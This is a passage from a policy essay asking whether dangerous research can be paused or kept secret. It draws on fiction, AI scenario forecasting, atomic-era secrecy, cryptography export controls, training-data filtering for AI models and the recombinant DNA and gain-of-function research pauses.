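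Writing a story also forces the writer to be specific. In *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that abstract argument is easier to abuse than fiction. Anyone can write "slavery is good for the slave", but it is much harder to write a believable story in which it is true, because readers notice when characters behave oddly. Similarly, one can propose in a single line that the authorities will stop all dangerous research, but Asimov had to decide which official turns down Potterley's application, what reason he gives, and whom he forgets to watch.

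Yudkowsky goes further and calls *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's 1852 novel, a valid argument against slavery, because it made readers feel what it was like to be separated from a husband or a child. He concedes that the book would have been a deception if enslaved people had not really felt those things, so the argument still depends on a fact outside the book. The economist Robin Hanson was unconvinced. He wrote that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, so a good writer can move them by choosing which dilemmas to present and in what order, and that he would rather read philosophers who argue openly. When applied to a halt, this dispute is mostly about the harm people would suffer with or without one. "The Dead Past" may help someone imagine a world without privacy, or a career spent under a licensing board, but it can't show whether the board would last. Yudkowsky grants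 in the same essay that no story can be a rational projection of the future.

### Banning physics, and a physics that somebody hid

Yudkowsky has also invented hypothetical cases about stopping science. *Should We Ban Physics?* (2008) begins with Marie Curie, who died of a blood disease caused by the radioactive substances she had isolated. She could not have known the danger, and only a fear of everything new would have saved her. But radiation therapy has since saved many people, and a general ban would also have deprived the world of the rest of physics.

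He then describes a proposal from a conference on global catastrophic risks. As he understood it, it amounted to a ban on any experiment that creates a new physical situation. A scientist could weigh a rock but could not purify radium. She could not even expose the rock to X-rays unless she could show that the same kind of X-rays hit rocks all the time. The Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, would have been forbidden, because its collisions are as energetic as those of cosmic rays but not exactly the same. (The person who proposed the policy disagreed that it went so far.)

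To make the best case for the ban, Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine that every possible universe exists, with every possible set of physical laws. In some of them, an intelligent species mixes two substances for the first time and destroys its world. Some species ban all new experiments until they have made themselves intelligent enough to reason without errors, and the rest keep experimenting. He thinks it is not obvious which group survives more often.

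This makes past survival less reassuring. People now know that mixing chemicals can't destroy the Earth, but the alchemists who first mixed them did not, and an unlucky species would have left nobody to learn from the mistake. The exercise is almost no use as a guide to policy, since nobody can count the survivors in other universes. One of the essay's readers argued that disasters of this kind should be rare, because simple physical laws would seldom allow a disaster that only an experimenter could set off. Another tried to calculate an acceptable risk for the collider. Suppose that all future science is worth a 10% chance of destroying the world, that physics makes up 10% of that science, and that the collider will supply 1% of the physics. The collider is then worth running if the danger is below 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. A third reader pointed out that 1% of the knowledge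 need not have 1% of the value. None of this addresses whether a ban would hold, because Yudkowsky calls a ban on physics totally infeasible politically and then sets the problem aside.

His novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), which he wrote to illustrate points about ethics and rational conduct, touches on enforcement. A human starship meets two alien species, one of them far more advanced. In the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, an officer called the Ship's Confessor asks the captain to suppose that the ancient Greeks could have made something like nuclear weapons from materials lying around. The captain says that history would have been shorter. The Confessor then asks how anyone can be sure they don't live in such a world, since a physicist who noticed an easy way to cause enormous destruction would hide it and invent a cover story to keep others from looking in the same place.

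The crew have just discovered that physicists did this. Their textbooks give a value for a physical constant that is ten billion times too small. No theory predicts the constant, so somebody had to measure it, and according to the textbooks this took a machine the size of a small moon, so nobody could check the value with ordinary equipment. With the true value, an ordinary ship's engine can make a star explode. The ship's engineer uncovers the secret by comparing human science with an archive from the other alien species, which had measured the constant for itself.

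The Confessor is right that if discoverers would hide a cheap superweapon, the fact that nobody has heard of one is only weak evidence that none exists. It doesn't follow that anybody has hidden anything. The plot also shows that any secret about nature is vulnerable, because an outsider can make the same measurement. The cover story is implausible, though, because the engineer confirms the true value with the ship's own engine, and any curious engineer could have done the same for as long as people have flown such ships. It worked only because Yudkowsky decided that none of them would try.

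### Testing a policy by writing its future

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has turned this kind of looking for holes into a method it calls scenario scrutiny. The writer takes a policy, tries to write a plausible history in which it makes the world better, and sees where the attempt runs into trouble. The group's *AI 2027* (2025) is a forecast of about fifty pages, told year by year and then month by month, in which companies automate AI research in 2027. *AI 2040* (2026) uses the same form to recommend that governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

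AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) recommends asking two questions at every step of a scenario: what happens next, and whether the world is in equilibrium. The world is in equilibrium when every government, company and person has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what the others are doing. A writer who has two rival countries sign a treaty must therefore ask how each would try to get out of it. Answering these questions can reveal that a proposal has no content or stops too early. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" AI may find that they have no idea who would do what, and the plan to beat China to human-level AI leaves open what the winner would do with the lead.

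The group's best example comes from its own drafts. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before AI could outdo human programmers. When they reached that point in the story, they realised that each country would need technology to check on the other, and that much of it did not exist. They added an emergency programme to develop it much earlier in the story's timeline, and changed their present-day recommendations to governments. A general argument could have missed this gap, because "a verified agreement" sounds like a single step.

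They compare a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but a builder who can't draw one shouldn't get it.

A scenario can still leave out how a halt would be achieved. *AI 2040* sketches a near-total ban, under which AI research becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and progress slows at least tenfold. A review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, objects that the sketch does not describe what this would take. The reviewer expects it to require massive and intrusive surveillance, some of it by AI, and a lot of conflict over which research counts as forbidden. Herbert can also skip this step in *Dune*, where the taboo is already ten thousand years old when the story opens.

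Other critics had trouble telling advice from prediction. According to Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, the United States in the scenario is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals have to behave believably. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he also admits that the final leap to superintelligence begins soon after humans hand some power to AIs in 2040 only because that timing helps the narrative flow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, told Lawfare, a legal publication, in August 2026 that he may regret having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He thinks serious domestic regulation would realistically come first and make a deal easier. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the American government never takes over the AI companies, although it would have strong political reasons to.

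Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, at first thought that too many unlikely things had to go right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), replies that real history is full of unlikely events, so a scenario without any would be even less believable. Both have a point. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance. A story has to pick one path, so this is no defect in a story. It is a serious defect in a plan that needs all ten steps, but much less of one in a plan that would still work if several of them went differently. Readers of a single scenario can't easily tell which kind of plan it describes.

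The AI Futures Project accepts most of this. It warns that people think an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail, and that the biggest risk for a scenario's writers may be becoming too attached to it. Brookings' *Rise of the Futurists* (2020) notes that planners are more likely to cling to a first estimate when they work from one scenario. The British government's science office, GO-Science, guards against this by writing several. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures, and leaves out any response by the British government so that officials can try their own policies in each. This set is better than a single scenario for testing whether a policy would survive bad luck, but worse for finding a step the policy is missing, because nobody has written out how the policy would unfold.

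### When fiction changes what people do

A story can influence science or policy without being good evidence about either. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914). He took his physics from the chemist Frederick Soddy, but wrongly imagined that the bombs would go on exploding for weeks. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and, as he later recalled, was impressed but regarded it only as fiction. The next year he thought of a nuclear chain reaction driven by neutrons. The novel could not have helped him find it, because nobody had discovered neutrons when Wells was writing. But Szilard said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

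In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan watched it at Camp David and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could happen. A week later Vessey reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. The screenwriters had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had been warning about insecure networks since 1967, so the film brought the president a real expert's concern that had not otherwise reached him. But it did not help anyone write a good rule. The directive gave the National Security Agency such broad powers that in 1987 Congress handed responsibility for most civilian government systems to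 another agency.

In these cases somebody checked the story against the facts, but research on AI policy suggests that people often don't check the larger stories they tell about technology. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos: MIRI's account of the danger from superintelligence, the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute that studies present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. It argues that all three treat the course of AI as largely fixed, and that this narrows the policies people will consider. Andreessen links his critics' worries to *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. This is Yudkowsky's mistake in reverse, because appearing in a film doesn't make a danger any less real.

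The charge of fatalism fits MIRI's manifesto badly, because MIRI is asking governments to stop the technology. Oldenburg and Papyshev also read only one text from each camp and did not trace any law back to these texts, so they show what the stories contain but only suggest what effect the stories have. They cite more direct evidence from Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that the official AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such talk helps to make itself true, because governments that have invested money and made promises because of it then need the technology to arrive.

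## Can dangerous knowledge be kept secret?

In Bacon's *New Atlantis*, secrecy works partly because the scientists live on an island nobody else knows about. But the physicists who tried to hide the first steps towards an atomic bomb in 1939 had colleagues and rivals in half a dozen countries, all reading the same journals.

### Szilard's request and the refusal in Paris

Around the start of 1939, physicists learned that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, can split a uranium nucleus and release energy, a process they called fission. If each split releases more than one neutron, those neutrons can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another, and he predicted that many people would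 think it too early to act until it was too late.

By January 1939 Szilard was in New York, with neither a job nor a home. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based largely on the physicists' private papers, reports that he asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission work quiet, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would happen and thought the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work in Paris, that he might soon send a cable asking for silence. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

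The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for withholding them. Fermi hated the idea but accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to delay publication. When he heard of the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, the number that determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

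At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

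Joliot refused in early April. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account, Smyth attributed the refusal to the publication of one letter. Weart found more reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and he and his colleagues expected someone else to publish first if they waited. They needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group were behind the plan, and Weart thinks they might have taken a request from Fermi or Bohr more seriously. A mistaken American press release had also convinced them that the Washington group had already revealed the main result.

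On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart traces official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to that paper. Szilard had won over almost everyone who mattered, but one capable team was enough to defeat his plan. The plan also strengthened the incentive to publish, because a laboratory could gain more credit by publishing when others kept quiet.

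### American censorship in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. The Americans, still at peace, carried on. Their government had set up a committee on uranium, but it did nothing about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper in February. He had also asked the committee to consider extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, since they had not yet made their names.

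He then asked Fermi to hold back a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactor they had in mind needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and the measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep the result secret. Later that year German physicists made the same measurement, got it wrong and gave up on graphite. They turned to heavy water, a rare form of water, and never had enough of it.

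Weart thinks publication might have changed the course of the German project, and so does Quist in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules. It is hard to say by how much. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), the historian cites an estimate that the project had only about 1,000 people. When the German armaments minister asked its best-known physicist, Werner Heisenberg, how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that the minister decided the physicists weren't serious. Correct data on graphite would have saved them from one mistake, but they would still have needed a large industrial effort.

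In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a result that pointed towards plutonium, without noticing its relevance to bombs. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group approved the harmless papers and circulated the rest among a few researchers, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks the group controlled everything that American journals printed on fission, though no law required this and no official had taken part.

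Breit's scheme was similar to the one that had failed fourteen months before. But the German army was now defeating France, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

### What a missing paper gives away

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, correctly, that the Americans had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own.

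The censors had hidden each result, but anyone who knew the field could see that a busy subject had suddenly gone quiet. Flyorov could learn from this that well-informed people abroad now thought the subject worth hiding, though not how to build anything. Many of his own colleagues then thought a bomb too remote to bother with.

Szilard had made a similar inference in 1939. A secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris that said Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard guessed that Joliot was working on fission. He was right about Joliot's work, although Weart could not establish what the telegram was really about.

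Flyorov's letter may not have changed much by itself. The New York Review of Books, reviewing Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in 1995, noted that Moscow also had a British report, supplied by a well-placed spy, which said that a bomb was feasible. Holloway says the report arrived in October 1941 but nobody acted on it at first, partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered research to resume in September 1942, after he had also heard about German work. Still, Flyorov had got his information from a library, without the help of a spy.

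A censor can make the gap in publications less obvious by letting harmless papers appear, as Breit did. Censorship would work better if it began before outsiders started following the subject, but most scientists don't believe in the danger that early. In 1935, when silence would have attracted no attention, leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction wouldn't work.

### Information that is "born secret"

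After the war, Congress wrote atomic secrecy into law. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, in December 1945, left basic science free and restricted only related technical information. But lawmakers had trouble drawing a line between the two, and early in 1946 they learned of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States. *Liminal 1946* (Restricted Data, 2013), a historian's chronology of that year, dates the harsh secrecy clause to committee changes in April. The final act created a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the nuclear material they need, and using that material to generate power.

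Most government secrets become secret when an official decides that they are. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it comes into existence, so people call it "born classified" or "born secret". Officials can later remove information from the category. Quist explains that the rule applies even when the author doesn't work for the government. Someone who worked out a forbidden fact at home could break the law by telling a friend.

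The rule interests people who draft treaties on AI research because it covers discoveries that nobody foresaw, which a list of secrets can't do. But it is hard to obey. People outside the government can't know exactly what is forbidden, because a precise list would give the secrets away.

Many veterans of the bomb project thought secrecy was a mistake. They argued that Soviet physicists could discover the same laws of nature for themselves, and that secrecy would at best slow them down a little. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile, and how it quickly became a test of how much they were free to say.

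### The *Progressive* case

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. The editors had refused to let officials rewrite it. The government admitted that some of the information was public, but argued that public facts can endanger the country once somebody puts them together.

Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and imaginative scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. He gave an example from the 1930s, when French physicists overlooked a simple point about chain reactions and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. The magazine's side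 argued that other countries would get the hydrogen bomb eventually. Warren replied that timing can matter, as when Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons came too late to affect the outcome of the war.

He then compared two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, but a later court could put that right. If he wrongly let it publish, he might help to cause a nuclear war. This reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything with a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe. It also supports an order only if the order keeps the information from spreading.

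His order did so for only six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Other newspapers published the information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine printed the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The lawsuit had also helped to authenticate the article. Readers could have dismissed Morland's account as a guess, but the secretaries of state and defence had told a court that it would help other countries to build the bomb.

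### Three physicists and a library

More than a decade earlier, the government had tested how well secrecy protected bomb designs. In the spring of 1964, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment, named after the question of which country would get the bomb next. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) explains that the laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could design one from unclassified information. The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

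They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They had to stay away from classified material, but they still needed security clearances, because under the born secret rule their own ideas would be secret. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, since even a raised eyebrow might have shown them that they were on the right track.

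The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took until April 1967. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that published the declassified documents, reports that the laboratory considered the design credible. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told Dobson that the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

A government in a hurry might have needed less than three years. The team chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and two reviewers remarked that a real country might prefer quick results. But Frank thought that not just any three physicists could have succeeded. These three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

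All this produced only a design on paper, which nobody had to build. An appendix to the report estimated that the plants for producing the nuclear material would cost about $60 million and need several hundred staff. International inspections focus on nuclear material, which is much harder to get than training in physics.

The laboratory classified the experiment's details but allowed people to know that the team had used only public sources and had succeeded. Those two facts were probably the most encouraging ones for any country thinking of trying.

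### Codes

Secrecy gives less protection when knowledge is nearly all that anyone needs. Cryptography, the science of codes, is close to that case, because a programmer with an ordinary computer can turn a published method into a working product. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had little competition from universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to do it in 1977.

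The journalist Steven Levy describes the government's response in *Crypto* (2001). In July 1977 an NSA employee named J. A. Meyer, writing as a private citizen, warned the engineers' society IEEE that publishing or presenting work on codes could break arms export law. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Hellman himself presented his students' papers at a conference that autumn. In 1978 the Patent Office, prompted by the NSA, imposed secrecy orders on two encryption inventions, one of them by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin. Both orders caused protests, and the government lifted them the same year.

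The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group that included academics recommended voluntary review, under which authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The arrangement resembled that of Breit's committee, but the country was not facing a world war, and many of the researchers regarded the NSA as an opponent. They kept publishing, and the academic field grew.

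The British government had already discovered the same ideas. James Ellis, who worked for its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the method that the MIT researchers found in 1977. GCHQ acknowledged this publicly only in 1997. Although it kept the secret well, its lead over open research was only about four years, because people who had never heard of Cocks solved the same problem.

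The American government also tried to keep strong encryption from leaving the country. Its export rules treated encryption software as a weapon, so companies often sold foreign customers a weaker version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and each further bit doubles the number. In 1995 a student in France broke one in about eight days by trying possible keys on many computers at once. By then the programmer Philip Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program, PGP, which soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996.

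Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence, and he sued in 1995. A judge ruled that source code, the text in which programmers write software, is speech under the American constitution. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court agreed, two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to suppress it. The court then withdrew this opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place, so the best-known ruling that code is speech did not become a binding precedent.

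### What secrecy costs the side that imposes it

During the Second World War the American government hid inventions on a much larger scale. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Daniel Gross, 2019) studies about 11,000 patent applications that the Patent Office had put under secrecy orders. An order stopped the patent's examination and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or apply for a patent abroad. Most of the orders were in advanced fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of them together at the end of the war.

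The orders are useful for research because some inventions in a field stayed hidden for several years while others did not, and later patents show which ones people built on. Gross found that the orders did keep sensitive technology out of public view, but they also reduced and delayed the inventions that followed from it, for American inventors as well as everyone else. The comparison isn't perfect, since officials picked inventions for their military value, and some of those might have found fewer uses in peacetime anyway.

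The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, had a similar problem internally. Its security rules allowed people to know only what they needed for their own jobs, and Quist reports that this caused a significant delay at least once.

### Leaving knowledge out of an AI model

An AI developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch on data filtered to remove text relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Because anyone can retrain an open-weight model, they also tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as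 earlier safeguards added after the main training had withstood.

The models could still use the dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects best when the text is also hard to find elsewhere. Filtering probably works less well against hacking, which depends largely on general programming and reasoning ability that a developer cannot remove without ruining the product. An attacker with enough data and computing power may also train the missing material back in, so filtering will mainly hinder people who use the model without modifying it.

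### Who is delayed, and for how long

How long a secret lasts depends a good deal on who wants it. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists and well-placed spies. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, estimate that intelligence shortened the Soviet bomb project by about a year. They work at the institute that grew out of the project's main laboratory, so they have some reason to credit the scientists more than the spies. Holloway, who has no such reason, also thinks the physicists could have built the bomb without the intelligence, only more slowly.

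If that estimate is roughly right, perfect secrecy would have delayed the first Soviet test from 1949 to about 1950. Getting uranium was a bigger problem for the project than missing information. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where their uranium would come from, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, around half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

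Germany had no comparable source inside the Allied projects and had made its own mistake about graphite, so withholding one measurement may have held it back for the rest of the war. Secrecy probably works best when a rival has made a mistake and doesn't know that anyone else has the right answer. It also works fairly well against small groups that lack the equipment to use what they know, although the lack of equipment is then the main obstacle.

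Secrecy works worst when the secret is short, easy to copy and useful on its own, like an encryption program. The first leak or independent discovery can then end the delay. A better way to train AI models may be just as short, but anyone who gets it still needs many chips to train a frontier model.

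## Do scientists stop when asked to?

Szilard asked other physicists to keep quiet about fission, but he never asked them to stop studying it. In 1974 eleven American biologists went further and asked scientists around the world not to do certain experiments. The biologists were among the few people able to do those experiments.

### The 1974 letter

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA, the molecule that carries genes, and to join pieces from different species into what they call recombinant DNA. To copy it, they usually attached it to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and put the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*. But *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. Scientists at a conference in 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. The academy asked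 for help from Paul Berg of Stanford University, who had already postponed his own experiment with DNA from a monkey tumour virus.

In July 1974 the journal *Science* printed the resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). It asked scientists to put off only two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter asked only for caution with a third type, which would join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

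Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They asked for an international meeting early the next year and for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* states that everyone observed it. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that nobody is known to have broken it.

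### Graded containment

About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They did not know how dangerous recombinant DNA was, so they agreed to match the precautions to a rough estimate of the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed rooms with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both. The precautions were to be strict at first and change as people learned more. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous disease-causing organisms, remained off limits.

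During the moratorium, biologists who wanted to do a forbidden experiment could only wait or disobey, but after Asilomar they could go ahead by building a safer laboratory or using a weaker strain of bacteria.

NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976, by which time some experiments had waited nearly two years. The feared accidents did not happen, and tests suggested that the laboratory strains of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or left them to committees at each institution. American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria for patients in 1982. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the alarm as a mistake.

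Institutions that take NIH money must still follow the guidelines. In August 2026, the agency proposed replacing them after nearly fifty years in a *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026). The draft policy would cover all NIH-supported laboratory research with known or potential biohazards, whether or not it involved recombinant DNA, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

### Why the biologists complied

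Only a few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and most of their leaders knew one another. They also shared materials. Stanley Cohen of Stanford, who had signed the letter, supplied one of the most useful plasmids and asked the laboratories that wanted it to promise not to make the riskier combinations. Almost all the work depended on public money, so a biologist who ignored the letter could expect trouble getting the next grant.

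Scientists who observed the moratorium also gave up little. It covered a narrow set of experiments, and the letter proposed a meeting to reconsider them. Because everyone was waiting, nobody expected to lose a discovery to a rival. Joliot had expected to lose one when he refused in 1939. Many biologists also feared that politicians would write stricter rules if scientists did nothing. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, did stop the riskier experiments there for several months.

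Scientists found it harder to comply once the potential rewards were larger. In 1977 several groups were racing to isolate the gene for insulin, which had obvious commercial value. One group, in San Francisco, used a plasmid before NIH had certified it. The researchers said they destroyed the material when they learned of the mistake and started again with an approved plasmid. The breach was small, but it happened within a year or so of the guidelines, at a leading university that depended on NIH.

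### Pausing research on dangerous viruses

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless. The dispute concerns work that could make a pathogen (a disease-causing organism or virus) spread more easily or do more damage. Supporters think such work can show which natural viruses to watch and can help scientists design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory, or that someone could copy the work.

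In 2011 two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including the leaders of both groups, announced a voluntary 60-day pause. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that the pause covered research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, as well as experiments with the viruses that had already spread between ferrets.

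The pause lasted about a year. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, three leading flu researchers called for work to resume when they judged that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. All 39 original signatories and one more then declared the pause over, but they told researchers who depended on US funding to keep waiting because the United States had not finished its own rules. *Transmission studies resume for avian flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues) lists the aims of the pause: to explain the benefits of the research, describe the safety measures, and give governments time to review their policies. The researchers kept their promise, but they chose what to stop and when to start again, and their aims imply that they expected the work to go on.

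The government imposed the next pause. In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, had several accidents with dangerous microbes. That October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* allowed exceptions for research urgently needed for public health or national security, and encouraged scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, the pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exceptions. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and introduced a system in which a group of government reviewers would weigh the risks and benefits of each proposal (NIH, 2017).

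President Trump returned to the issue in May 2025 with an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write one. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes how NIH announced two days later that it would stop accepting applications for such work. The policy took more than fourteen months. Because the suspension depended on the policy being finished, it had no real end date, and the scientists who were waiting had no control over the writing.

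The United States Government (2026) published the new policy on 20 July 2026. The policy forbids federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful. Earlier rules concentrated on particular pathogens, but this policy applies to any biological agent. A single independent board will review borderline proposals, and it may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years.

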